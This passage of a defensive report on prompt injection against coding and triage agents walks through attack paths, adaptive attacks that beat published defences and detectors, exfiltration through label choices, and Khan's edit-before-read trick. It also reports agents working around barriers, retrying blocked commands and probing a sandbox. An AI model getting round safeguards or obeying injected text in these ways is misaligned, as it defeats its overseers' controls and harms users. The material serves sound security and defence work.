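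All of these verdicts benefit from hindsight, since a path is much easier to find after reading about the attack. The verdict on the shell is the safest, because the security company Aikido had publicly described the same configuration mistake. A fair test of the verdict on the cache would be to give the December configuration to analysts who didn't know about the attack.

### A constructed redesign

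This example and its numbers are invented. A project runs an agent that sorts new issues. The agent reads three uncontrolled inputs: the issue text, the comments and any pages they link to. It has four sinks: a shell, the network, write access to the repository, and a build cache shared with the release job. Any input can influence any sink, which gives 3 × 4 = 12 paths.

The developers split the job in two. The reader, a model with no tools, receives the text and may return only one label from a fixed list of eight, such as "bug" or "question". A separate program that uses no model checks that the answer exactly matches one of the eight labels, then applies it. Otherwise, it leaves the issue for a person. Three inputs now lead to one sink, so 3 × 1 = 3 paths remain, and the worst result is a wrong label.

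That result depends on several details:

- The program must take the issue's number from GitHub, not from the reader. Otherwise a stranger could relabel other people's issues.
- No label may start another job. If "approved" triggered a release, a wrong label could do far more harm.
- An ordinary program must fetch the linked pages before the reader starts. If the reader could choose addresses, it would have a network sink again. The fetching program must also refuse addresses inside the company's network, because a stranger supplies the links.
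- The reader must not see anything secret. One choice among eight labels conveys three bits, so an attacker could extract a random 128-bit key through 43 issues.

Even a wrong label can cause harm. If a stranger's text made the tool label a report of a serious flaw as a question, the maintainers might not read the report for weeks. Khan's report to Cline waited 39 days even though no attacker had interfered with it.

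### What the split costs

Cline had set up its agent largely to provide a first response, but the reader can't search the code, reply to the person who opened the issue or suggest a fix. GitHub Next's *Meet the Workflows* (2026), from a research team at GitHub, describes a compromise. The team's agent has read-only permission for issues and may add only seven labels, but it also examines the codebase and posts a comment with advice. Apache's *Issue Triage Agent* adapts this agent to run once each weekday instead of whenever someone opens an issue.

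The comment makes the agent much more useful and adds a sink. An attacker might get the agent to recommend a harmful command in the project's name. GitHub Next's design stops the agent from running the command, but a user who trusts the project may run it.

Another option is to keep a powerful agent and let only maintainers start it. Cline used to offer a sample job that responded to comments on issues and had permission to write to those issues. The current sample has three parts. One checks that the person asking for help has write access to the repository, another runs the agent with a read-only token, and the last posts the answer. Cline separates reviewing from posting in the same way for pull requests.

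This check controls who starts the agent, but not who wrote the text it reads. Khan, in *Copilot or Coconspirator*, showed how an attacker could exploit this gap. After a maintainer read a harmless issue and assigned it to GitHub's Copilot agent, the issue's author could add hostile instructions in the seconds before Copilot read it, then restore the original text. GitHub fixed this in July 2025. Other teams can prevent it by giving the agent a saved copy of the text the maintainer read.

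Cline warns users of the sample that the agent can still run any shell command, read the provider's key and reach the internet. It recommends setting a spending limit on the key and keeping other secrets out of the job. The warning doesn't mention the cache, but the agent could probably write to that too, based on Khan's account of how it works. A project that copies the sample should keep the cache out of its release jobs, as Cline now does. Cline has been stricter with its own repository, where Rizwan promises that any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell.

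### Why the number of paths does not measure risk

The constructed redesign removes nine of 12 paths, but that doesn't make it 75% safer. Some other designs for the same invented project show why:

| Design | Inputs × sinks | Paths | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 3 × 4 | 12 | An attacker's code in a release |
| Original agent without linked pages | 2 × 4 | 8 | An attacker's code in a release |
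| Agent with only a shell | 3 × 1 | 3 | An attacker's code in a release |
| Reader that can label and comment | 3 × 2 | 6 | Harmful advice in the project's name |
| Reader that can only label | 3 × 1 | 3 | A wrong label |

Ignoring linked pages removes four paths but hardly reduces the risk, because an attacker can put the same text in the issue. The agent with only a shell has as few paths as the label-only reader, but its shell can still reach the network and the shared cache unless something else confines it. The reader that comments is much safer than the shell-only agent, even though it has twice as many paths.

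The count also depends on how the analyst draws up the list. Counting issue titles separately from the rest of the text would give the original agent 16 paths, with no change to the agent itself. The total means little, but the list is useful for making sure that somebody considers every pair.

The analyst also has to judge how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do. Suppose the original agent's replies save the maintainers ten hours a month. At $100 an hour, switching to the label-only design would cost the project $12,000 a year in lost help. Suppose also that a malicious release would cost everyone affected $2 million. If the original agent creates a 1% chance of one each year, the expected cost is $20,000 a year, and the label-only design is worthwhile. At 0.5%, the expected cost is $10,000, and the label-only design looks too expensive. Nobody can estimate such a chance precisely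 enough to tell 1% from 0.5%. The project may also reach a different answer from its users because most of the loss would fall on other people, as it would for a vendor deciding whether to delay a launch.

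## Which defences work, and how well?

Vendors train models to ignore injected instructions. Companies add filters, approval prompts, sandboxes and restricted credentials, and some developers redesign the tool so that hostile text can influence less of what it does. These defences differ in how much they depend on the model behaving well. Training depends on it entirely, whereas a firewall blocks a connection whatever the model outputs. Most of the figures below are for training and filters, which offer the weakest guarantees.

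### Training the model to resist

Vendors train a model against prompt injection by exposing it to many attacks and rewarding it for continuing with the user's task. OpenAI generates such attacks with GPT-Red, a model it built to attack its other models. Vendors publish the results in system cards, reports that accompany new models.

Two recent system cards use attacks collected by Gray Swan, a company that tests how well AI systems resist attackers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the public competition that produced the collection. Their co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, and the British and American government institutes for AI security. Competitors looked for hidden instructions that would make an agent do serious harm, such as leaking private data or destroying files.

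The table combines results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A scenario is one simulated task with a place where the attacker can insert text.

| Test | Attacker | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks (Anthropic) | Fixed attacks written by people | Up to 15 per scenario | Opus 5: 0.2% after one attempt, 2.0% within 15. GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.1% and 20.0% |
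| Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks (OpenAI) | Fixed attacks written by people | Up to 15 per scenario | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% within 15. GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% |
| Coding (Anthropic) | A program tuned on earlier models | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | Opus 5: 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios |
| Operating a computer through its screen (Anthropic) | A program tuned on the test cases | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | Opus 5: 0.54% of attempts, 1 scenario |
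| Web browsing (Anthropic) | Professional testers | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | Opus 5: 3.70% of attempts, 11 scenarios |

Astra's 8.5% can't be compared with Opus 5's 2.0% because the test conditions differed. OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on, while Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards. Anthropic tested competitors through their public services, which may have safeguards of their own. The two sets of attacks also differ, since Sol failed more often in OpenAI's test than in Anthropic's.

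Even the ranking of models depends on the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-Red's indirect attacks on the three versions of GPT-5.6 succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Gray Swan's attacks, reported in Anthropic's system card, produced the reverse order, with success rates within 15 attempts of 43.9% against Luna, 30.4% against Terra and 20.0% against Sol. A buyer choosing the most resistant version from OpenAI's figures alone would therefore have picked the one that did worst against Gray Swan's attacks.

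Astra's failure rate against GPT-Red's indirect attacks was 0.21%. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red's approach to train its models, so the result partly measures how well Astra resists a kind of attacker it was trained against. The Gray Swan result is more informative because people outside OpenAI wrote those attacks.

A perfect score can also mean that a test was too easy. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attacks in a coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 succeeded 78.6% of the time. In the July coding test, 7.03% of attacks on Opus 4.8, a later model, succeeded. The July test was probably harder, though the newer model may instead have been less secure when coding.

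With Opus 5, that 7.03% fell to 0.56%. Some of the drop may come from the method, because the attacking program was tuned on earlier models. If those included Opus 4.8, the attacks suited it better than Opus 5. But training has probably made a real difference, because the rate for computer use fell by a similar amount, from 7.14% to 0.54%, in a test where Anthropic tuned the attacker directly on the test cases.

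### Attackers who adapt

Someone who sees an injection fail can rewrite it and try again, as Simakov did with her Jira tickets. Testing a defence against a fixed collection of attacks doesn't account for this. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured how much it matters by attacking 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get forbidden answers. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

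The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues built programs that propose an attack, try it on the defended model, score the result and use the score to produce a better attack. One program used an LLM to suggest changes to the most successful attacks, and another retrained the attacking model on the scores. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants.

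Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Two of them, spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, rely on wording alone. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Known attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive program beat both more than 95% of the time. One successful attack presented the attacker's task as a necessary step towards the user's own, so repeating the user's request didn't help.

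Defences based on training did no better. StruQ, a structured-query system from Berkeley, had stopped many injections in early tests, but the adaptive attacker beat it in every case, often by imitating the system's own instructions. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained for use in agents, the attack success rate rose from 2% with known attacks to 96% with adaptive ones.

Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker a lot of computing power and tested each defence in isolation on models that are now old, so their percentages don't predict how often a current product would fail. But they are strong evidence that a near-zero success rate for known attacks is a poor guide to how often an attacker who keeps trying will succeed. The Gray Swan figures for Opus 5 and Astra are therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of the risk.

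Anthropic cites this work as a reason for testing with attackers that adapt. It also argues that its tests favour the attacker, since real attackers don't know the target's setup and could be detected on every attempt. This argument is reasonable for a company's private systems but weaker for a coding agent that anyone can buy, because an attacker can practise on the same product without the target noticing, as Khan did on a copy of Cline's repository.

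### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent. The probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* calls a 1% success rate a meaningful risk. The rate matters because attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

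Two sources give measurements to compare with the formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for an older model after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, and the system card for Opus 5 gives several more.

| Model and test | Success of one attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
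| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% (13 of 40 scenarios) |
| Opus 5, operating a computer | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% (1 of 14 scenarios) |

(The measured 63% for Opus 4.5 matches the 1% example only by coincidence.)

The formula overestimates every time because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. In the computer-use test, 0.54% of 2,800 attempts is about 15 successes, and all of them came from one of the 14 scenarios, where the attacker succeeded in about 7.5% of attempts. A company whose work resembles that scenario faces a much higher risk than the 0.54% average.

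The company can't be sure of the 13 other scenarios either. If the true success rate in one of them were 1.5%, 200 independent attempts would still have about a 5% chance of all failing.

Real attackers may also do better than the formula predicts, because they learn from failed attempts. They can also send the same text to many victims instead of attacking one repeatedly. If a hostile package description reaches 10,000 agents and works on 0.2% of them, the attacker can expect about 20 successes.

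### Filters around the model

A filter inspects text before the model reads it, or the model's output before anything acts on it. The filter is usually another, smaller model, so it has the same kinds of weaknesses. Nasr and colleagues tested four detectors and got past three of them in more than 90% of attempts, and past the fourth, PIGuard, in 71%. These attackers could see the detector's confidence score, which a real attacker often can't, but people in the competition also produced many successful attacks.

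Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary workplace messages, such as a note saying that company policy required deleting a file after a calendar change. A detector strict enough to block that note would also block many real messages. If an agent reads 1,000 harmless documents and tool results a day and the detector wrongly blocks 1% of them, someone has to deal with ten false alarms daily.

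MELON, another of the 12 defences, runs the agent twice on the same material, once with the user's request and once with a request only to summarise. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the material probably caused it. The adaptive program succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the second run. When the researchers gave it a description of how MELON worked, it produced texts that took effect only during the run with the user's request, and its success rate rose to 95%.

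Filters look better in tests of complete products. Anthropic's filters, called probes, check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. In the coding test, probes cut the share of attempts that succeeded against Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%, and the number of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded from 13 to 4. For Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, the share of successful attempts fell only from 0.45% to 0.41%.

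Auto mode combines the probes, which check the model's input, with the classifier, which checks each action. Anthropic reasons that an attacker therefore has to defeat both. In the browsing test, none of the 1,290 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded with auto mode on. Against Opus 4.8, 31.5% of attempts succeeded when the model ran on its own and 0.08% succeeded with auto mode on.

That is a large improvement, but it concerns attacks that use hostile instructions, and Rehberger's attack on Claude Code used none. Nasr and colleagues also found that adding more detectors didn't solve the underlying problem. They still recommend detectors as a limited part of a defence, because detectors are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers.

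Vendors don't claim that training and filters will be enough. When OpenAI retrained the agent in its Atlas browser and strengthened the safeguards around it in December 2025, it warned that prompt injection was unlikely to disappear soon (eWeek, *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats*, 2025).

### Human approval

An approval prompt prevents harm only if it appears at the right moment and the person refuses. In some products, the model controls when the prompt appears. OpenAI tested this with agents in simulated offices that had ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. The agents were given a confirmation policy, which lists the actions that need the user's approval.

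The policy cut the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs that ended in an unauthorised transaction from 38.0% to 7.4% in the relevant test. Astra had less room to improve, and its overall rate of harmful outcomes fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Its rate of data leaks was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. These were not tests of prompt injection, and they don't show how often a real user would spot a bad request.

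The effectiveness of human approval is harder to measure. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that developers get used to prompts and start approving risky actions without reviewing them, but gives no figure for how often this happens. Simakov and Dartmouth described the same fatigue from experience.

A high approval rate wouldn't prove fatigue, because nearly all requests are harmless. If a developer sees 40 requests a day and one in 4,000 is hostile, they will see a hostile one about every 100 working days. Someone who approves 99.9% of requests could be reviewing them carefully or approving them without reading them. To tell which, a company would have to plant safe test requests that developers ought to refuse, and count how many they approve.

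Even an attentive reviewer can judge only what the approval prompt displays. Approval works well when the request shows the whole effect, as with a short email and its recipient or a payment and its amount. It works badly when the effect depends on something outside the request, as with the setup command in 0DIN's demonstration and the file copy in SymJack. The prompt also doesn't show whether the developer's instructions or a stranger's text led to the request.

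NVIDIA recommends approving each sensitive exception separately. If an agent reuses earlier approvals, a developer who allows one legitimate change to a start-up file might also allow an attacker's change a week later. Developers will only tolerate being asked every time if the requests are rare, so NVIDIA recommends letting the agent work freely inside its project folder and pre-approving the few outside actions it needs.

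Some products replace the person with another model. Codex's Auto-review feature checks certain commands that would run outside the sandbox and blocks those it judges unsafe. This removes the fatigue, but the reviewing model can be wrong, and the agent may try to get around a refusal. OpenAI found that Sol did this in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, mostly by retrying a similar command, while Astra never did.

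### Limits outside the model

Agents sometimes work around restrictions even when no attacker is involved. In another of OpenAI's tests, agents met a barrier such as an access error or a content policy. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs, and Astra in 19%. The tests mostly covered low-stakes situations and ran without the usual safeguards, but the results are still a good reason to enforce a limit in software instead of only telling the agent about it.

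Anthropic reports that during internal use, a sandbox blocked an early version of Opus 5 from searching the web. The model tried a technique similar to one that an earlier model had used successfully, but this sandbox didn't have the same weakness. Anthropic saw attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in less than 0.01% of the completions it monitored.

NVIDIA considers three limits mandatory, based on its own attacks on such tools:

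- The agent can connect only to approved network addresses.
- It can't write files outside the project folder.
- It can't change its own configuration files, wherever they are.

The operating system should enforce these limits because its controls cover every program in the sandbox, however it was started. If the coding agent's own software enforces them, it can inspect a command before it starts but not the programs that the command then launches, so an attacker can use an approved program to start a forbidden one.

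Restricting network traffic blocks two of the most direct routes to damage. An attacker's program can't open a connection that lets the attacker control the machine, and it can't send files to an unknown server. In 0DIN's demonstration, the hidden command would still have run, but it couldn't have reached the attacker's machine. NVIDIA also recommends limiting which servers can answer DNS queries, because programs can hide stolen data in the names they look up.

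Restricting an agent to approved sites doesn't prevent data theft through those sites, as Guan's and PromptArmor's attacks showed. A company can reduce this risk by giving the agent access to fewer services and limiting what it can post there, but an agent that comments on public issues always has a public channel through which data can leak.

Blocking the agent from writing outside the project folder prevents many attacks that outlast a session. A developer's home folder contains start-up files that run automatically, settings that determine where programs send data, and folders where the system looks for common programs. An attacker who can change any of these may regain control after the agent has closed. For the most sensitive files, NVIDIA recommends a company-wide ban on writes that applies even if a developer approves the change.

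Configuration files need separate protection because many are inside the project folder. They include rules files, MCP settings and hooks, which are commands triggered automatically by certain events. Hooks and MCP start-up commands often run outside the sandbox, so an agent that can edit them can escape from it. NVIDIA proposes letting only the developer edit these files, by hand. If that limit had applied to the build in NVIDIA's earlier study of Codex, the malicious library couldn't have written a new AGENTS.md. However, the limit also prevents an agent from updating its own instructions when the project changes.

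These limits don't stop hostile configuration that was already in the repository when the agent opened it, such as the helper programs in TrustFall. NVIDIA therefore recommends sandboxing the entire programming environment, including hooks and MCP start-up programs, instead of only the commands that the model requests.

Credentials also need limiting, because programs in a sandbox often inherit every secret in the developer's environment, including those for unrelated projects. NVIDIA recommends starting with no credentials and adding only those the task needs, preferably through a broker, a separate program that issues short-lived tokens on request. An attacker who controlled the agent could still do whatever a token allows until it expires.

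Many sandboxes share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the rest of the machine, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which makes escape harder. It needs extra computing power, but NVIDIA says the overhead is often modest compared with the time taken by calls to the model. A company can also delete the sandbox after each task, or rebuild it weekly, so that old secrets and downloaded code don't accumulate. Researchers reported flaws in coding agents' sandboxes during 2026, so the sandboxes need regular updates.

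NVIDIA gives no success rate for these limits comparable to those for training. The argument for them is based on how they work and on attacks that succeeded without them, such as Amiet's on CodeRabbit. But they can't detect a false result, so an agent in a perfect sandbox could still report that a dangerous change is safe. NVIDIA's guidance expressly excludes inaccurate or manipulated output from its scope.

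### Designs that separate reading from acting

A sandbox limits what the whole agent can do. A developer can also design the agent so that the part that reads strangers' text has little influence over the part that acts. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the strict principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six ways to achieve this, at least partly.

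**Action selector.** The model translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the result. For example, a customer-service bot might only be able to send a link to the last order or point to the password settings. Because the bot doesn't read the order, hostile text in it can't influence the bot, but the bot also can't answer questions about what the order contains.

In the **plan-then-execute** pattern, the agent writes a fixed list of actions before it reads anything untrusted. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add a third action or change the recipient, but it can change what the email says.

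In the **map-reduce** pattern, a separate model reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer. If the task is to email this month's invoices to the accounts department, each model answers only yes or no for one file, and another step collects the files marked yes and sends them. A hostile file can still be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it can't affect how the agent treats the other files. The label-only reader in the redesign of Cline's bot uses the same kind of limited answer.

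Willison proposed the **dual LLM** design in 2023. A privileged model plans the work and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. When the quarantined model finds an email address in a document, ordinary software stores it under a name such as VAR. The privileged model can then instruct the software to send a message to VAR without seeing the address.

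In the **code-then-execute** design, the privileged model writes a complete program that calls tools and passes untrusted text to models without tools. For the calendar request, the program would read the calendar, have a quarantined model format the entries, and send the result to the boss's address. The program's structure is fixed before any hostile text arrives, but the text can still alter the body of the email, as in the plan-then-execute design.

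With **context minimisation**, the software removes text from the context once it has served its purpose. For example, a customer might ask a car dealer's bot for a quote and add an instruction to offer a huge discount. The bot turns the request into a database search, and the software then deletes the customer's message before the bot writes its reply, so the instruction can't affect the quoted price.

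These designs protect best when the developer knows the steps in advance, which usually isn't possible with a coding agent. The agent reads error messages to decide what to do next, and a plan written before the first test can't cover every error. Of the six designs, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues match only the dual LLM to their example of a software engineering agent.

For the package-update agent, a quarantined model could read the release notes and return a list of renamed functions. Ordinary software would accept a new name only if it had the right format and the old name appeared in the project's code. The privileged model would then make the changes. This would stop instructions in the release notes from reaching the privileged model, but it would also block a useful paragraph explaining that a function now behaves differently. The developer would have to read that paragraph or rely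 on the tests to reveal the problem.

### CaMeL and information-flow control

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a code-then-execute system. This design makes it possible to track taint for each piece of data instead of marking the whole session as tainted. Each piece of data has its own variable in the program, and ordinary software can record which variables contributed to which results.

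Information-flow control uses these records to decide what the program may do. Each value carries labels showing where it came from and who may see it, and a value computed from several others inherits all their restrictions. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against the company's policy.

Suppose an agent answers a customer's ticket using an internal design document, and the ticket contains a hostile instruction to send the whole document. The document's label allows only employees to see it, so any reply containing text derived from it gets the same label. The software blocks the reply because the recipient is a customer. It would block the reply even if the attacker had complete control of the model that wrote it.

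Microsoft has developed a system of this kind called FIDES. PYMNTS describes it as preventing indirect prompt injection deterministically, meaning that the outcome follows from fixed rules and doesn't vary with the model's output. The guarantee covers only what the rules forbid. An attacker can still mislead an employee if the policy lets tainted text reach them, and the software will release a confidential document if someone has labelled it as public.

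This defence also prevents the agent from finishing some tasks. In the ticket example, the customer may have needed one harmless fact from the design document, and the software would block that as well. A person could review the reply and release it, but frequent exceptions would tire reviewers just as approval prompts do. Someone also has to write the policy and label the data, which is easier for a tool with ten well-defined functions than for a coding agent with a shell.

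Before choosing a design, a company can measure how much the restrictions limit the agent on the company's own work. It could take 50 tasks that developers completed last month, run the agent on them with and without the restrictions, and count how many it finishes in each case. If the count fell from 40 to 34, the company could compare the six lost tasks with the attack paths the restrictions close.

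### The defences compared

The table starts with the defences that depend most on the model behaving well.

| Defence | Path it blocks | What remains | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | Hostile instructions the model has learned to resist | New wordings, repeated attempts, and attacks without an instruction | Some refusals of legitimate requests |
| Filters | Known or clumsy attack texts | Texts that look like ordinary work | False alarms |
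| Human approval | Actions whose whole effect appears in the request | Delayed or hidden effects, and prompts approved without reading | Frequent interruptions |
| Restricted network traffic | Remote control, and theft through unknown sites | Theft through approved sites | Upkeep of the list, and blocked downloads |
| Sandbox with protected configuration | Changes outside the project and to the agent's instructions | Damage inside the project, hostile configuration already there, and sandbox flaws | Setup, and some edits by hand |
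| Short-lived, narrow credentials | Use of a stolen credential later or on other projects | Anything the credential allows before it expires | Setting up a broker and defining each task's access |
| Action selector or fixed plan | Untrusted text choosing the agent's actions | False content in permitted actions | No response to surprises |
| Map-reduce or dual LLM | Untrusted text reaching the model that has tools | Wrong answers in the permitted format | Loss of useful detail, and more model calls |
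| Information-flow control | Data reaching a recipient or tool that the policy forbids | Mistakes in the policy or labels, and false content in permitted output | Writing policies, and unfinished tasks |

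## What do standards, regulators and vendors ask for?

A company choosing among these defences can consult plenty of official advice, most of it voluntary. The advice is usually more specific about an agent's permissions than about whose text the agent reads. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is binding, but it applies mainly to software makers and doesn't mention prompt injection.

### OWASP's lists and cheat sheet

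The Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet is the most practical document for a team that uses coding agents. In it, OWASP tells readers to understand the trust boundaries around an agent before applying any controls, and lists the main places where an attacker could write text. A team can then turn the recommended measures into settings, such as blocking the installation of very new packages, requiring named reviewers for changes to rules files, and flagging any pull request in which an agent deleted tests.

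The cheat sheet doesn't include a step for finding the connections peculiar to one company, such as a link between Zendesk and Jira.

OWASP also publishes two ranked lists of risks. It released a new edition of the first, *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026), on 3 August. Prompt injection is still ranked first. Invicti, which sells security testing, reports in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that excessive agency rose from sixth to third. Excessive agency means giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom than its task needs. Invicti quotes the list's central advice: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." Developers should instead build the surrounding system so that a fooled model can't break anything important.

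The second list covers agents. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* dates it to 9 December 2025. OWASP now treats the two lists as complementary, one for models used as a component of an application and the other for models that act through tools and memory. Both apply to a coding agent. The agentic list introduces a principle of "least agency", which Aikido, a security company, explains as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks.

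These lists are good for checking an inventory of sources that a company already has, but like any list of risks or techniques, they can't supply the inventory. For each source, an analyst can ask whether its text could hijack the agent's goal or poison its memory, two risks on the agentic list.

In September, OWASP (2026) announced that it had also received the Agent Control Standard as a donation. The standard covers enforcement while an agent is running, so it applies after a company has decided what to connect.

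### Advice from governments

On 1 May, CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on agents by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners. The agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. Taken literally, this would rule out a common way of using coding agents, since an agent with a developer's full permissions has broad access and a company's source code is often sensitive.

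The agencies recommend threat modelling when an organisation plans to deploy an agent, and security controls wherever information enters or leaves the system. The organisation would need to know where those points are, so the advice implies an inventory of them, but the agencies don't list making one as a step.

Their advice on permissions is clearer. System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval, and an agent should never change its own privileges. At least two of the agents that Lee and colleagues tested for *Takedown* broke these rules.

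The agencies say that LLM agents "should consider the trust level of data sources when making decisions". This recommendation is weak if the model itself judges trust, because an attacker's text can influence its judgement. Ordinary software could enforce the same idea by recording where each piece of data came from, as CaMeL does.

For threat modelling, the agencies point readers to OWASP and to MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques attackers use against AI systems. They warn that OWASP's 2025 list and ATLAS focus on LLM vulnerabilities and may not fully cover attacks unique to agents. OWASP's agentic list fills part of that gap. ATLAS is more useful for planning tests than for finding sources.

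The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has several projects on agents, but its detailed controls are unfinished. In January, NIST (2026) asked the public for information on how to secure AI agents. In an outline from the same month, NIST (2026) plans five volumes of "control overlays", which adapt its catalogue of security controls to AI. The volume on agents comes last, and NIST expects to finish the series in 2027. NIST's project page still lists single-agent and multi-agent systems as proposed use cases.

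NIST has moved faster on identity. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity, with minimal, temporary and revocable access, and a record of its actions that it can't alter. An agent's permissions should be separate from what it decides to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle.

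These principles address the confused deputy problem directly, because software outside the model would decide whether each request is allowed. They help less with false results, which an agent can produce without exceeding its permissions.

A draft taxonomy by Hamin (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, followed on 9 November. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of a system's life at which they occur. Its purpose is to give later standards a common vocabulary. (Readers may be puzzled by its references to "SI systems". NIST now writes "super intelligence" for AI, following an executive order of September 2026.)

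Advice specifically about coding assistants is older. The French and German cybersecurity agencies published theirs in October 2024. The French agency, ANSSI (2024), described the assistants mainly as tools for generating code, tests and documentation. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted German-French Recommendations for the use of AI programming assistants*, the agencies recommended a risk analysis and checks on generated code. Those checks don't address what an agent does to the developer's machine while writing the code.

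| Document | Does it lead to a list of uncontrolled inputs? | How specific is it? |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's cheat sheet | Nearly: it names common sources, but not how to find a company's own | Settings and checks for coding agents |
| OWASP's two top-ten lists | Indirectly, by naming risks to check each source against | Ranked risks for any LLM application or agent |
| MITRE ATLAS | No, it catalogues attackers' techniques | Detailed on techniques, for testers |
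| Joint agency guidance | Indirectly, through threat modelling and controls at every entry point | Detailed on permissions and oversight, general on inputs |
| NIST's identity principles | No, they concern what an agent may do | Design principles, with a practice guide to follow |
| NIST's draft taxonomy | No, it supplies terms for attacks and defences | Definitions |
| French and German recommendations | Possibly, as part of a risk analysis | Mostly about generated code |

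The British NCSC's interim advice of August 2026 is closer to the method than the other government documents are, because it specifies what a threat model should cover, including the services an agent can reach. A company that followed it would still need to ask the inventory's three questions about each service.

### What vendors leave to their customers

Vendors' default settings matter because many developers never change them, and a company's threat model can go out of date when a vendor changes a default. The table compares positions that vendors took in 2025 and 2026, in their products or in replies to researchers.

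| Product | Default or control | What the vendor leaves to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Auto mode, on by default on most plans since August 2026, checks actions with a classifier | Deciding whether to trust a folder, which Anthropic treats as consent to the project's whole configuration |
| Cursor | Companies can switch off auto-run or restrict it to approved commands | Reviewing each MCP server and connecting only trusted content |
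| Codex | Auto-review checks certain commands that would run outside the sandbox | Avoiding malicious packages, whose code can run during a build anyway |
| Cline's sample GitHub job | Only people with write access can start the agent, which has a shell and internet access | Limiting spending on the model key and keeping other secrets out of the job |

All four vendors leave customers to judge whether outside material is safe, which is reasonable when customers have the information they need to judge it. A maintainer who copies Cline's sample can see which secrets the job contains, but TrustFall showed that a developer who trusts a folder in Claude Code may not have the information they need.

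OWASP also says that the developer who accepts and commits AI-generated code is responsible for it. That rule works for code because the developer can read it before committing it. It doesn't settle who is responsible for a program that starts before the agent has written anything.

Payments to researchers don't show a clear boundary either. GitHub eventually paid for Guan's report on Copilot, while Anthropic declined Adversa AI's report on the trust prompt. A vendor's rejection of a report doesn't prove that the path it describes is harmless, because the vendor may only have decided that closing the path was the customer's job.

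### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, puts more of that job on the maker. It covers software and hardware products on the EU market that connect to a device or network, wherever the maker is based. It largely excludes free open-source software unless someone supplies it commercially.

Most of the duties start on 11 December 2027. A maker must then assess and document the product's security risks, ship it with secure default settings and without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and fix vulnerabilities throughout a stated support period. It must also give researchers a contact address for reporting flaws, which would have helped Amiet and Hamiel, who got no reply from some of the companies they contacted. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

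The Act requires the risk assessment to cover "reasonably foreseeable use" as well as the purpose the maker intended. This could weaken the argument that a user causes an attack by asking an agent to open a stranger's repository, because makers can easily foresee that use. An assessment that left out uncontrolled inputs would be hard to defend, even though the Act doesn't tell makers to list them.

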